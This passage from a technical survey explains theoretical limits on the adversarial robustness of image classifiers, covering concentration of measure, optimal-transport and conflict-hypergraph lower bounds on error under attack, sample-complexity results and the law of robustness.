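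A more direct test is to search for an error region that grows slowly. For a minimum error rate $\alpha$, the lowest possible error under attack is the smallest value of $\mu(E_\delta)$ over all sets $E$ with $\mu(E)\ge\alpha$. One minus this value is the intrinsic robustness. Nobody can search every set, so researchers search a simple family and measure its members on sampled images. For per-pixel attacks, the 2019 paper *Empirically Measuring Concentration* used sets whose complement is a union of boxes. Any set of measure at least $\alpha$ with a small neighbourhood is evidence against strong concentration, even if sets outside the family have smaller neighbourhoods.

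Prescott and colleagues searched half-spaces instead. The distance from an image to a half-space has a simple formula, and half-spaces are optimal for normal distributions under Euclidean distance. Their estimates stabilized with about a tenth as much data. For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, they raised the estimated intrinsic robustness from about 82% to above 93%, which lowered the estimated error under attack, including errors made without an attack, from about 18% to below 7%. These figures are estimates of what the data permit. The most robust trained network in Bunzel's 2026 list still has an error of about 25% under attacks of this size.

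Correlated data can have error regions that grow this slowly. For example, suppose a normal distribution has a standard deviation of 10 in its most variable direction, and the error region is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to that direction. If the region holds 5% of the probability, a Euclidean budget of 1.74, the length of an 8/255 change in every coordinate, enlarges it only to 7.1%. With a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the same budget would enlarge any region of 5% to at least 54%.

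The estimate shows that concentration does not make the observed error unavoidable, but it does not provide a classifier that does better. A half-space chosen only for slow growth is unrelated to the labels, and a classifier that erred only there would have to be correct everywhere else. Zhang and Evans (2022) therefore took label uncertainty into account. They found that leading networks err disproportionately on images whose correct label is uncertain, and they considered only error regions with enough such images. This restriction can only lower the intrinsic robustness, because it excludes some slow-growing regions. Exact lower bounds for a given data set use the labels more directly, since they depend on the distances between examples of different classes.

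### The 2026 experiments on input dimension

Real images can be more localised at higher resolution and still become easier to attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tested this with photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and images from ten image generators, all resized to several widths. It measured localisation by fitting a box around each class, aligned with the class's directions of greatest variation, and calculating $\lambda=-\ln(\text{volume})/n$. The typical side of such a box is $e^{-\lambda}$, compared with 1 for the cube of all images.

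For the seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 for images 32 pixels wide to 2.91 for images 96 pixels wide, so the typical side fell from 0.45 to 0.05. The cube theorem gives a useful guarantee for such a class only if $\pi$ times the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds roughly $\lambda$. The attacks in the study succeeded with mean squared changes below 0.001, which are too small for the theorem to explain their success.

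These volumes are less reliable at high resolution. The seed data contain only 300 original images per class, which the researchers expanded to about 30,000 by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering them. At a width of 96 pixels, the space has 27,648 dimensions, nearly as many as there are images, which makes the boxes look too thin. The box around all the seed classes together also had a typical side of only 0.10 at this width, so most of the localisation was common to all classes and does not establish the separation that Pal and colleagues require.

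The main experiment covered 192 networks, one for each combination of the three data sets, four image widths (64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels), four architectures and four training conditions. The training conditions were ordinary training, adversarial training, and two that cleaned the images before classification. For each network, the researchers measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the result for the most robust network at each width.

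| Data | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.000667 | 0.000100 | 0.000074 | 0.000043 |
| Food | 0.000316 | 0.000149 | 0.000087 | 0.000057 |
| Generated images | 0.000071 | 0.000038 | 0.000006 | 0.000003 |

For food, the required perturbation shrank only relative to the images. Its Euclidean length rose from 2.0 to 5.2 between the smallest and largest images, while the Euclidean length of the images grew about sixfold.

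Steering an image into a chosen class also became easier. The paper proves that reaching a label that fills at least a fraction $V_0$ of the cube adds only about $\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$ to the guaranteed distance, or 1.2 for a label that fills 1%. The proof assumes bounded densities, which the researchers' own measurements call into question. In the experiments, targeted attacks on the seed images needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones at 64 pixels, and 2.3 times at 400. For the generated images, the ratio did not fall consistently.

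The paper leaves open whether geometry, the data or the networks are responsible. The reasoning about enlarged digits suggests that the networks are. Averaging blocks of pixels cannot increase the mean squared change, so a classifier of large images could first shrink them and then apply the best classifier of small images. If the small images are such averages, the best achievable robustness, measured this way, cannot fall as resolution rises. The researchers resized by interpolation, so the argument is only approximate, but the data alone are still unlikely to have caused the sixfold to twentyfold declines.

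### Class regions that fill the input space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, blame the model explicitly. They study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which they call its perceptual manifold. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate the dimension of the samples with the participation ratio,

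$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. The ratio equals the number of dimensions if all variances are equal, and it equals 1 if only one is nonzero.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy and no robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Photographs of a single class had a ratio of about 10, or about 20 by an estimate based on nearest neighbours. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network accepts exponentially many images that no person would. Most of the images sampled from the network look like noise. For a standard network trained on the larger ImageNet photographs, the ratio exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs.

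The proposed explanation for adversarial examples is that a region extending in nearly every direction passes close to every image. Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions that lay further from random noise. Even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250, and their samples resembled recognisable animals in only a few of their lowest-dimensional classes.

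The ratio measures how widely the samples spread, not the dimension of the region. If a network's confidence varies continuously with the input, every point in the region lies in a small full-dimensional ball inside the region, so the region's dimension is 3,072 for both robust and fragile networks. The sampling procedure also creates part of the correlation. Uniform noise has a ratio close to 3,072, and if a network becomes confident after a slight change to that noise, its samples remain nearly as spread out as the starting points. A low ratio and a long distance from noise may therefore both reflect the same resistance to small changes.

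Starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances but ranked the networks similarly, so the link between distance and robustness extends to real images. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension of its class regions, so the experiments do not show that doing so would make a network robust.

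## Finite data sets whose classes lie too close together

Limits based on concentration of measure require assumptions about the whole data distribution that are hard to check for photographs. We don't need these assumptions for a finite set of labelled examples, because the lowest error any classifier can achieve on the set against the pointwise adversary depends only on which examples lie close together. A computer can often calculate this error exactly.

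### Conflicting pairs

An input's perturbation set is the set of points within distance $\delta$ of it. A classifier is robust on an example if it gives the correct label to every point in the example's perturbation set. Two examples conflict if they have different labels and their perturbation sets overlap, which happens whenever the examples are at most $2\delta$ apart. By the midpoint argument of Pydi and Jog, no classifier is robust on both examples in a conflicting pair.

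In one example, six equally weighted points lie on a line, with class A at 0, 1 and 5, class B at 1.5, 6 and 9, and a budget of 0.5. Points of opposite classes conflict if they are at most 1 apart, so the only conflicting pairs are (1, 1.5) and (5, 6). Every classifier makes at least one error on each pair under attack, and the pairs share no point, so the error under attack is at least 2/6. A classifier that answers A below 5.5 and B from 5.5 upwards achieves this minimum, failing only at 1.5 and 5.

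A classifier with no ordinary errors does worse. The adversary can move 1 onto 1.5 or 1.5 onto 1, and such a classifier gives the wrong answer in both cases. It also fails on at least one of 5 and 6, so its error under attack is at least 3 in 6.

For larger data sets, the conflict graph has an edge between every two conflicting examples. A matching is a set of edges that share no endpoints, and each of its edges forces a separate error. The number of errors is therefore at least the size of the largest matching.

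Some classifier does no worse. To build it, we give up on a smallest possible set of examples that includes at least one endpoint of every edge. The remaining examples do not conflict, so the classifier can answer A on the perturbation sets of the remaining A examples and B everywhere else. With two classes, every edge joins an A to a B, so by König's theorem the set we give up has exactly as many members as the largest matching.

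### The transport formula

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extend this result to arbitrary distributions. Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the input distributions of two equally likely classes. Set the cost $c(x,x')$ to 0 if the perturbation sets of $x$ and $x'$ overlap and to 1 if they do not, and let $C$ be the lowest average cost of transporting $P_A$ to $P_B$. The lowest error under attack is then

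$$L^*=\frac{1-C}{2}.$$

In the example, the best plan pairs 1 with 1.5 and 5 with 6, each at cost 0, and 0 with 9 at cost 1. So $C=1/3$ and $L^*=1/3$, as before.

To prove the lower bound, let $r(x)$ be 1 if a classifier is robust at $x$ and 0 otherwise. For $x$ from class A and $x'$ from class B,

$$r(x)+r(x')\le 1+c(x,x'),$$

because the classifier can be robust at both only if their perturbation sets are disjoint. Averaging over the best transport plan shows that the robust accuracies on the two classes add up to at most $1+C$. Overall robust accuracy is half this sum, so the error is at least $(1-C)/2$. Bhagoji and colleagues use duality to show that some classifier attains this value.

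The bound also holds for any narrower family of classifiers, such as networks of a fixed architecture, because restricting the choice cannot lower the minimum. Unlike Dohmatob's limit from concentration, the bound can be positive even when a classifier makes no ordinary errors.

An order-2 adversary can also exploit more distant pairs, as in the midpoint attack described earlier. With the same budget of 0.5, it can force an error of at least 35% on the six examples.

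### Bounds for whole distributions

For two normal classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and identity covariance, Bhagoji and colleagues find that a linear classifier is optimal. If $\mu$ has length 2 and the Euclidean budget is 0.5, the 6.7% error given earlier for the best linear classifier is therefore the lowest that any classifier can achieve.

When the adversary may change every coordinate, the best classifier depends on how large the changes can be. Suppose one coordinate of $\mu$ is 1.5 and 400 others are 0.1. The most accurate classifier uses all 401 coordinates and has an error of 0.6% without an attack. Changes of 0.1 per coordinate raise its error to 20%, because they can erase the class difference in the 400 smaller coordinates. The most robust classifier against changes of this size uses only the largest coordinate and has an error of 6.7% without an attack and 8.1% under one.

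Exact values are rarely available for other distributions. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derives bounds from simpler properties of the two classes. The published versions treat examples as conflicting only if they lie within one budget of each other, which makes them weaker than necessary. With the correct distance of two budgets, one of them becomes

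$$L^*\ \ge\ \frac12\left(1-\Big(\frac{W_p(P_A,P_B)}{2\delta}\Big)^p\right).$$

In the optimal transport plan for $W_p$, at most a fraction $(W_p/2\delta)^p$ of the mass travels further than $2\delta$, by Markov's inequality, so $C$ cannot exceed this bound.

Dohmatob's bound can be far below the true minimum. In the six-example set, $W_1=3.5$, so the order-1 bound is positive only for budgets above 1.75. At a budget of 3, it guarantees an error of at least 21%, whereas the exact minimum is 50%. For the two normal classes with $\|\mu\|=2$, $W_p=4$ at every order, so the bound is zero or negative for budgets up to 2. At a budget of 2, the exact minimum is already 50%.

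A second bound uses only how far inputs lie from their class centres. If at most a share $\alpha(t)$ of each class lies further than $t$ from its centre, and the centres are $D$ apart, then $L^*\ge\frac12-\alpha(\delta-D/2)$ for $\delta\ge D/2$. This bound is much looser in high dimension. For the same two classes in 3,072 dimensions, a typical input lies 55 from its centre, so the bound is vacuous until the budget $\delta$ reaches about 57.

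### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, knowing which pairs of examples conflict is not enough to determine the minimum error. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the graph with a conflict hypergraph, whose edges can join more than two examples. A hyperedge joins examples of different classes if their perturbation sets all share a point. For Euclidean distances, this happens when some ball of radius $\delta$ contains all the examples.

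Suppose three equally weighted examples of different classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side length 1. For perturbation budgets from 0.5 up to but not including $1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$, every two perturbation sets overlap, but no point lies in all three. A classifier that assigns one label to each point can be robust on at most one example, so its error is at least $2/3$. A classifier that outputs probabilities can lower the expected error to $1/2$ by giving each of the two classes a probability of one half in every overlap. Once the budget reaches $1/\sqrt3$, all three sets share a point. The probabilities there add up to 1, so every classifier has an error of at least $2/3$.

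In general, let $p_i$ be the weight of example $i$, and let $q_i$ be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to the correct label anywhere in its perturbation set. Dai and colleagues prove that a classifier can achieve given values $q_i\ge0$ exactly when they add up to at most 1 within every hyperedge. Each single example also counts as a hyperedge. The minimum error is therefore

$$L^*=1-\max_{q\ge0}\ \sum_i p_iq_i\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_{i\in e}q_i\le1\ \text{ for every hyperedge } e.$$

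This is a linear program, which standard software can solve if there are not too many hyperedges. Its dual solution describes an optimal attack, which moves the examples in a hyperedge to a shared point with suitable probabilities. Finding the best classifier that gives each input a single label is NP-hard for three or more classes.

Leaving out the larger hyperedges removes constraints, so the computed value is still a valid lower bound. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) shows how much weaker the bound can become. If the optimal attack merges a mass $m$ from each of three classes, and never merges more than three, keeping only pairs lowers the bound by at most $m/2$. In the triangle with a budget above 0.577, $m=1/3$ and the bound falls from $2/3$ to $1/2$, which is the maximum drop of $m/2$.

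The same constraints give bounds for cross-entropy. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) derives them from the conflict graph for two classes, and *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) treats several classes and other convex losses. In the six-example set, the best classifier gives the correct class a probability of one half on each of the four conflicting examples, for a loss of 0.693 each, and a probability of one on the other two. The average worst-case loss is therefore at least 0.462 for any classifier. Any model that fits these examples with an ordinary loss near zero has an adversarial gap of about 0.46 or more.

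### Bounds on image data

Dai and colleagues calculated the minimum error for telling the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 apart under Euclidean attacks:

| Budget | All training images | 1,000 training images per digit | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| 3.5 | 25.9% | 22.8% | 21.8% |
| 4 | – | 40.8% | 39.9% |

The classes of CIFAR-10 lie further apart than those of MNIST. The average distance from an image to the nearest training image of another class ranges from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks, compared with 4.3 to 7.1 for the MNIST digits. Dai and colleagues report a minimum error of zero for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2, four times the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5 for this benchmark. At a budget of 3 they found about three million conflicts, each among three images, so the minimum error is positive.

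Bhagoji and colleagues also tested attacks that can change every pixel by up to a set limit, using 2,000 training images from each of two classes. For the MNIST digits 3 and 7, the lower bound on error was almost always zero when the limit was below 0.5 of the pixel range. At 0.5, the adversary can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so the bound rises to 50%. For cats and horses in CIFAR-10, the bound became positive only when the limit exceeded 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255.

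Larger hyperedges had little effect on the ten-class bounds at small budgets. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, adding conflicts among three and four images did not change the bound. At a budget of 4, computing the bound from pairs took about three minutes. Adding triples took almost three hours, and a run that included groups of four did not finish within a day. Dai and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the minimum error, which stayed close to the lower bounds up to budgets of about 3 for MNIST and 4.5 for CIFAR-10.

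Trained models have errors far above these minimums. Dai and colleagues trained a network on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images of planes, birds and ships with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Its error under attack was about 60% at a budget where the minimum is near zero. Random guessing would give 67%. Larger networks helped only at a budget of 1, the smallest tested. The researchers also removed images that even the optimal classifier cannot always get right, but at a budget of 3 this raised the error over all images from 57% to 64%.

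Models with proven robustness did little better. The best that Dai and colleagues found had errors on MNIST of 27% at a budget of 1.52 and 44% at a budget of 2. On CIFAR-10, the errors were 60% at a budget of 1 and 80% at a budget of 2. Dai and colleagues put the minimum possible error at zero in all four cases. This is slightly too low for MNIST at a budget of 2, where conflicts among the digits 1, 4 and 7 alone force an error of about 0.14% on the full training set.

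Some of the forced errors at large budgets may be harmless. The most difficult digit pairs are 4 and 9, and 7 and 9. An image halfway between a 4 and a 9 may have no clear label, but the calculation still counts one of the two answers as wrong.

### Fresh data and classifiers that nobody can learn

A positive lower bound on the error for a large sample implies a similar bound for fresh data. Because the best classifier is chosen to fit the sample, the minimum error on the sample is on average lower than the minimum on fresh data, as with the risk that Kim and Kwon study. The table fits this pattern, since the bound for all training images exceeds the bound for 1,000 per digit wherever both are available. If the roughly 18,800 training images of these digits are independent draws, then by McDiarmid's inequality the 11.0% bound at a budget of 3 implies, with 99% probability, that the minimum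 error on fresh digits is at least 9.8%.

A bound of zero on a sample is much less informative. Suppose two equally likely classes have the same standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, so every classifier has a 50% error on fresh data even without an attack. Two random inputs lie about 78 apart. At a budget of 30, which is more than half the length of a typical input, a sample of 1,000 examples per class will almost certainly contain no conflicts, so the bound will be zero. Dohmatob notes that the number of examples needed to estimate the transport cost reliably grows exponentially with the dimension.

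The classifier that achieves the minimum on a sample may have memorised it. In the coin-flip example, such a classifier has perfect robust accuracy on the sample but learns nothing about new inputs. The large gaps on CIFAR-10 therefore show that the training images did not make the networks' errors unavoidable, but not that a classifier robust on new photographs is achievable. Dai and colleagues leave open whether the networks cannot represent a robust fit to the training images or the training method fails to find one.

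## How many examples and parameters a robust fit needs

Even if the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, a developer may have too few examples to find one, or a model with too few parameters to represent one. Having too few examples can force errors under attack with any learning method, while having too few parameters only forces the function to be steep, which is a weaker conclusion.

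### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, consider two equally likely classes with labels $y=\pm1$. An input with label $y$ is normally distributed around $y\theta$, with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The learner does not know the vector $\theta$, which has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The standard deviation $s$ is a constant times $d^{1/4}$, and noise of this size can hide the signal in any single coordinate. The adversary may change every coordinate by up to $\delta$.

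A single example gives the estimate $w=yx$, which is $\theta$ plus noise, and a linear classifier with these weights is already accurate. On a fresh input, the signal adds up over the coordinates to about $d$, while the noise terms mostly cancel, leaving about $s^2\sqrt d$. For $d=3{,}072$ and $s=4$, the signal is about 3,072 and the noise is typically about 900, so the error is roughly 0.04%.

However, the noise in the weights helps the adversary, because an attack that shifts every coordinate by $\delta$ can lower the score by $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the coordinates of $\theta$ are normally distributed, this sum is about 10,100 for $w$ and 2,450 for $\theta$. With $\delta = 0.3$, the attack cancels almost the whole signal of the one-example classifier and raises its error to nearly 50%, but it cancels less than a quarter of the signal of a classifier that uses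 $\theta$.

At larger budgets no learning rule does better. Draw the coordinates of $\theta$ from the standard normal distribution. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every rule for turning $N$ examples into a classifier has an expected error under attack of at least

$$\frac12\,\Pr\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{N}{s^2+N}}\;\max_j|v_j|\le\delta\Big),$$

where $v$ is a standard normal vector in $d$ dimensions.

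To prove this, let $m$ be the best estimate of $\theta$ from the sample, which is the average of the $y_ix_i$ multiplied by $N/(N+s^2)$. Given only the sample, a fresh input with label $y$ is normally distributed around $ym$, with the same spread for both labels. The adversary subtracts $ym$, which gives both classes the same distribution, centred at zero, so no classifier can do better than chance. This perturbation is within the budget if no coordinate of $m$ exceeds $\delta$ in absolute value. Each coordinate of $m$ is normal with variance $N/(N+s^2)$, which gives the formula.

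With $d=3{,}072$, $s=4$ and an attack budget of 1, every learning rule given one example has an expected error of at least 44%. A classifier given $\theta$ would fail under the same attack on fewer than one input in a million. With two examples, the lower bound nearly vanishes at this dimension, but in higher dimensions it stays large for more examples. At $d=150{,}528$, with $s^2$ scaled in proportion to $\sqrt d$, the expected error with five examples is still at least 41%.

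In general, robust learning in this model takes at least on the order of $\delta^2\sqrt d/\ln d$ examples. Averaging about $\delta^2\sqrt d$ examples is enough for perturbation budgets up to 1/4, so the lower bound is tight up to a logarithmic factor. The perturbation in the proof depends only on the sample and the label, so the same two vectors, one for each label, work against every learning rule.

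The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the class's own pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for accuracy, and linear classifiers again need on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, to be robust. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first is robust after training on a single example. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer to networks greatly reduced the number of training digits needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

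Schmidt and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-10 against attacks. It fitted the training images even under attack, but on test images its robust accuracy was 47% and its ordinary accuracy about 87%. The 47% was the best published robust accuracy at the time, and the leader of Bunzel's 2026 list reaches 75%. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. These networks needed more data to become robust, but the experiments don't show that every learning method would. The theorem does cover every learning method, but only for Gaussian classes.

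### No extra cost in the worst case

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) seems to contradict this. It proves that requiring robustness raises the number of examples needed for learning in the worst case by at most a constant factor.

Their measure of a class of classifiers is its VC dimension $V$, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers through the origin, $V=d$. Suppose some classifier in the class makes no errors under attack. Then, for every data distribution and every set of permitted perturbations, on the order of

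$$\frac{V+\ln(1/\eta)}{\alpha}$$

examples are enough to reach an error under attack of at most $\alpha$ with probability $1-\eta$. Ordinary learning has the same optimal rate. If no classifier in the class is perfect, $\alpha$ becomes the excess over the best one, and the denominator becomes $\alpha^2$.

The method trains a robust classifier on each subset of the examples and takes a majority vote, with every subset weighted equally. To bound the error, call an example hard if the vote built from all the other examples fails on it under attack, and let $q$ be the number of hard examples. For each hard example, fix a perturbed input on which that vote fails. Every classifier trained on a subset containing the example classifies this input correctly. Of the subsets that omit the example, at least half produce a classifier that gets the input wrong.

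Counting these failures shows that at least one subsample in 16 fails on a fifth or more of the hard examples. Such a subsample must omit every hard example on which it fails, and only a share $2^{-q/5}$ of all subsamples omits a given set of $q/5$ examples. A class of VC dimension $V$ can produce at most about $(eq/V)^V$ different error patterns, which is too few to account for one subsample in 16 when $q>60V$, so $q\le60V$. A fresh example is as likely to be hard as any other, so the expected error under attack is at most about $60V/N$.

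The two results are compatible because they describe different distributions. For linear classifiers in 3,072 dimensions and a target error of 1%, the worst case requires on the order of 300,000 examples, with or without an adversary. In the Gaussian model, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs on the order of $\sqrt d\approx55$, which is still far fewer than ordinary learning needs in the worst case. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that the need for extra examples in the Gaussian model is specific to that distribution.

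The final vote behind their guarantee need not belong to the original class, and for some classes with $V=1$ no method restricted to the class can learn robustly at all. The guarantee also requires extra computation. Montasser's concurrent *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) proves the same rate when a perfect classifier exists, and shows that a learner using robust training as a black box may need a number of training runs that grows with the dual VC dimension, which can be exponential in $V$, whereas three runs are enough for ordinary learning. For neural networks the guarantee is usually vacuous, because their VC dimension is typically at least on the order of the number of weights.

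### The law of robustness

Now suppose that the model has to fit the data with a limited number of parameters, $p$ (unrelated to the Wasserstein order). Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a small model can then fit noisy labels only by being steep somewhere. Their theorem has four main premises:

- The labels lie between $-1$ and $1$ and are noisy. Given the input, the label still has an average variance of $\sigma^2>0$.
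- The model $f$ fits the sample below the noise level, with a mean squared error of at most $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of a few distributions that do. For every function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, the probability that $f(x)$ deviates from its mean by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$. Random points on a sphere of radius 1 are an example.
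- The parameters are bounded, within a set of diameter $W$, and a unit change in them changes the output by at most $J$.

If $N$ and $d$ are large enough, then with probability at least $1-\eta$ every such model satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{C\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{p\,\ln(1+60WJ/\varepsilon)+\ln(4/\eta)}},$$

where $C$ depends only on the isoperimetry constant $c$.

The proof uses the fact that a function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on such data. For $L=1$ and $d=3{,}072$, the output typically differs from its mean by about $1/\sqrt d\approx0.018$. If the labels are random signs, an exact fit requires the output to differ from its mean by at least 1 on all examples of one sign, which is about half of them. Each of these deviations has probability of order $e^{-d/(2cL^2)}$, so a function chosen in advance fits the whole sample with probability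 at most about $e^{-Nd/(4cL^2)}$.

As in Gao's covering argument, a class with $p$ parameters can be treated as a finite list of functions, where the logarithm of the list's length is about $p$, up to the logarithmic factor in the theorem. Some function on the list is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least of order $Nd/L^2$, or equivalently $L\gtrsim\sqrt{Nd/p}$. An approximate fit must still correlate with the noise. If $z_i$ is the noise in label $i$, the average of $f(x_i)z_i$ must be at least $\varepsilon/4$, and isoperimetry makes this as unlikely for a smooth function as an exact fit.

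For 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions and 10 million parameters, $\sqrt{Nd/p}=\sqrt{15.36}\approx3.9$. Lowering this to 1 would require about 154 million parameters. Distances here are in units of the typical input length. If a model with Lipschitz constant 3.9 outputs $\pm1$ at an example, its output cannot change sign within a distance of $1/3.9\approx0.26$. A perturbation a quarter as long as the image is plainly visible, so even taken literally, this figure would not explain imperceptible adversarial examples.

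The figure of 3.9 also leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows how the bound scales but is not a certified limit for any network. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the bound with an explicit factor of $\varepsilon/512$ and a logarithm of at least $\ln48$. With $c=1$ and an exact fit to random signs, the proven bound for this example is at most 0.004. This bound is trivial because fitting opposite labels at two perpendicular inputs of length 1 already requires a Lipschitz constant of at least $\sqrt2$.

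This scaling law is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere lie more than 1 apart, so a function can fit them with a separate smooth bump around each one. Storing the bumps' centres and heights takes $N(d+1)$ parameters, and the Lipschitz constant stays bounded. A model with fewer parameters can first project the inputs onto about $p/N$ dimensions, but this brings them closer together and raises the Lipschitz constant to the order of $\sqrt{Nd/p}$. Enough parameters make a smooth fit possible, but gradient training can still produce a non-robust network at any width.

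### Relaxing the premises

The law doesn't constrain fits to noiseless labels, because a smooth function with few parameters may then fit them. For an exact fit, $\varepsilon=\sigma^2$, so the factor $\varepsilon/\sigma$ equals $\sigma$. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets are inaccurate or mislabelled. Flipping $\pm1$ labels at this rate gives $\sigma\approx0.36$, which lowers the 3.9 in the example to 1.4. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer can avoid the law by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level.

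Some limit on the parameters is necessary, because a single unbounded number can encode an enormous list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with unbounded weights that violates the law. But *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLU, without restricting the weights. With $m$ hidden units and inputs that are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/m}$, up to one logarithmic factor. Such a network has about $md$ parameters, so this is the same rate as in the original law.

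Shmalo counts functions instead of weights in the proof. Each ReLU unit creates a kink along a flat boundary, and kinks on different boundaries cannot cancel. When a unit's direction is scaled to length 1, crossing its kink changes the slope by the unit's coefficient. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can change by at most $2L$, so no coefficient exceeds $2L$, however large the original weights were.

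Isoperimetry is the premise that images are most likely to violate. Peter replaces it with a weaker form of concentration in which large deviations are only exponentially rare, as for Laplace noise. The same rate then holds if the parameter term under the square root is at most $61N$. With 50,000 examples, the model must therefore have fewer than 790,000 parameters even in the most favourable case. Beyond that limit, the bound weakens by a further factor that grows with model size, and Peter constructs data for which this weakening actually occurs.

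Wu and colleagues drop concentration altogether and assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ then varies by at most $2L$, which is enough to prove that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \varepsilon\sqrt{N/p}.$$

The factor $\sqrt d$ is gone, and for the example above the square root is only 0.07. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that as many parameters as examples may be enough for a robust fit. This is unproven, because a weak lower bound does not show that a smooth fit exists. For isoperimetric data, the stronger bound rules out a smooth fit with so few parameters.

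Their other bound holds for any function, whatever its number of parameters:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \varepsilon N^{1/d}.$$

As the number of points $N$ in a ball grows, some must come close together, and noise gives some of these neighbours different labels. The distances shrink at a rate set by $N^{1/d}$, where $d$ is the dimension, so in high dimension they shrink extremely slowly. For CIFAR-10, $N^{1/d}$ is barely above 1. More data therefore eventually makes a smooth fit to noise impossible, but only once $N$ grows faster than exponentially in $d$.

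The effective dimension of image data is uncertain. If CIFAR-10 behaved like isoperimetric data in 20 dimensions, $\sqrt{Nd/p}$ for the 10-million-parameter network would be 0.32 instead of 3.9. Bubeck and Sellke make a similar calculation for MNIST and describe it as highly speculative. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, they estimate that a robust fit would need $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters. In an experiment they cite, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For the 14 million images of ImageNet, they estimate $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, at least ten times as many as the robustly trained networks of 2021 had.

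### Classifiers and robust generalisation

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure for classifiers, because multiplying all scores by 100 multiplies it by 100 and changes no prediction. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead, which they call class stability. They consider a finite class of $|\mathcal F|$ classifiers, with $\ln|\mathcal F|\ge N$, whose lowest population error $R^*$ is positive. Under isoperimetry and mild regularity conditions, with high probability every classifier whose training error is at most $R^*-\varepsilon$ has a class stability below the larger of

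$$\frac{K}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|}{Nd}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad K\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\varepsilon)}{d}}$$

for some constant $K$. The logarithm of the class size plays the role of $p$. With about as many parameters as examples, the average distance to the boundary is of order $1/\sqrt d$, and keeping it constant takes on the order of $Nd$ parameters.

Isoperimetry limits the usefulness of this result. The signed distance to the boundary is 1-Lipschitz, so it too is nearly constant on such data. A classifier whose class stability is far above $1/\sqrt d$ therefore gives almost every new input the same label. The result is relevant to real classification only for mixtures, in which each cluster can have its own label. Von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to mixtures.

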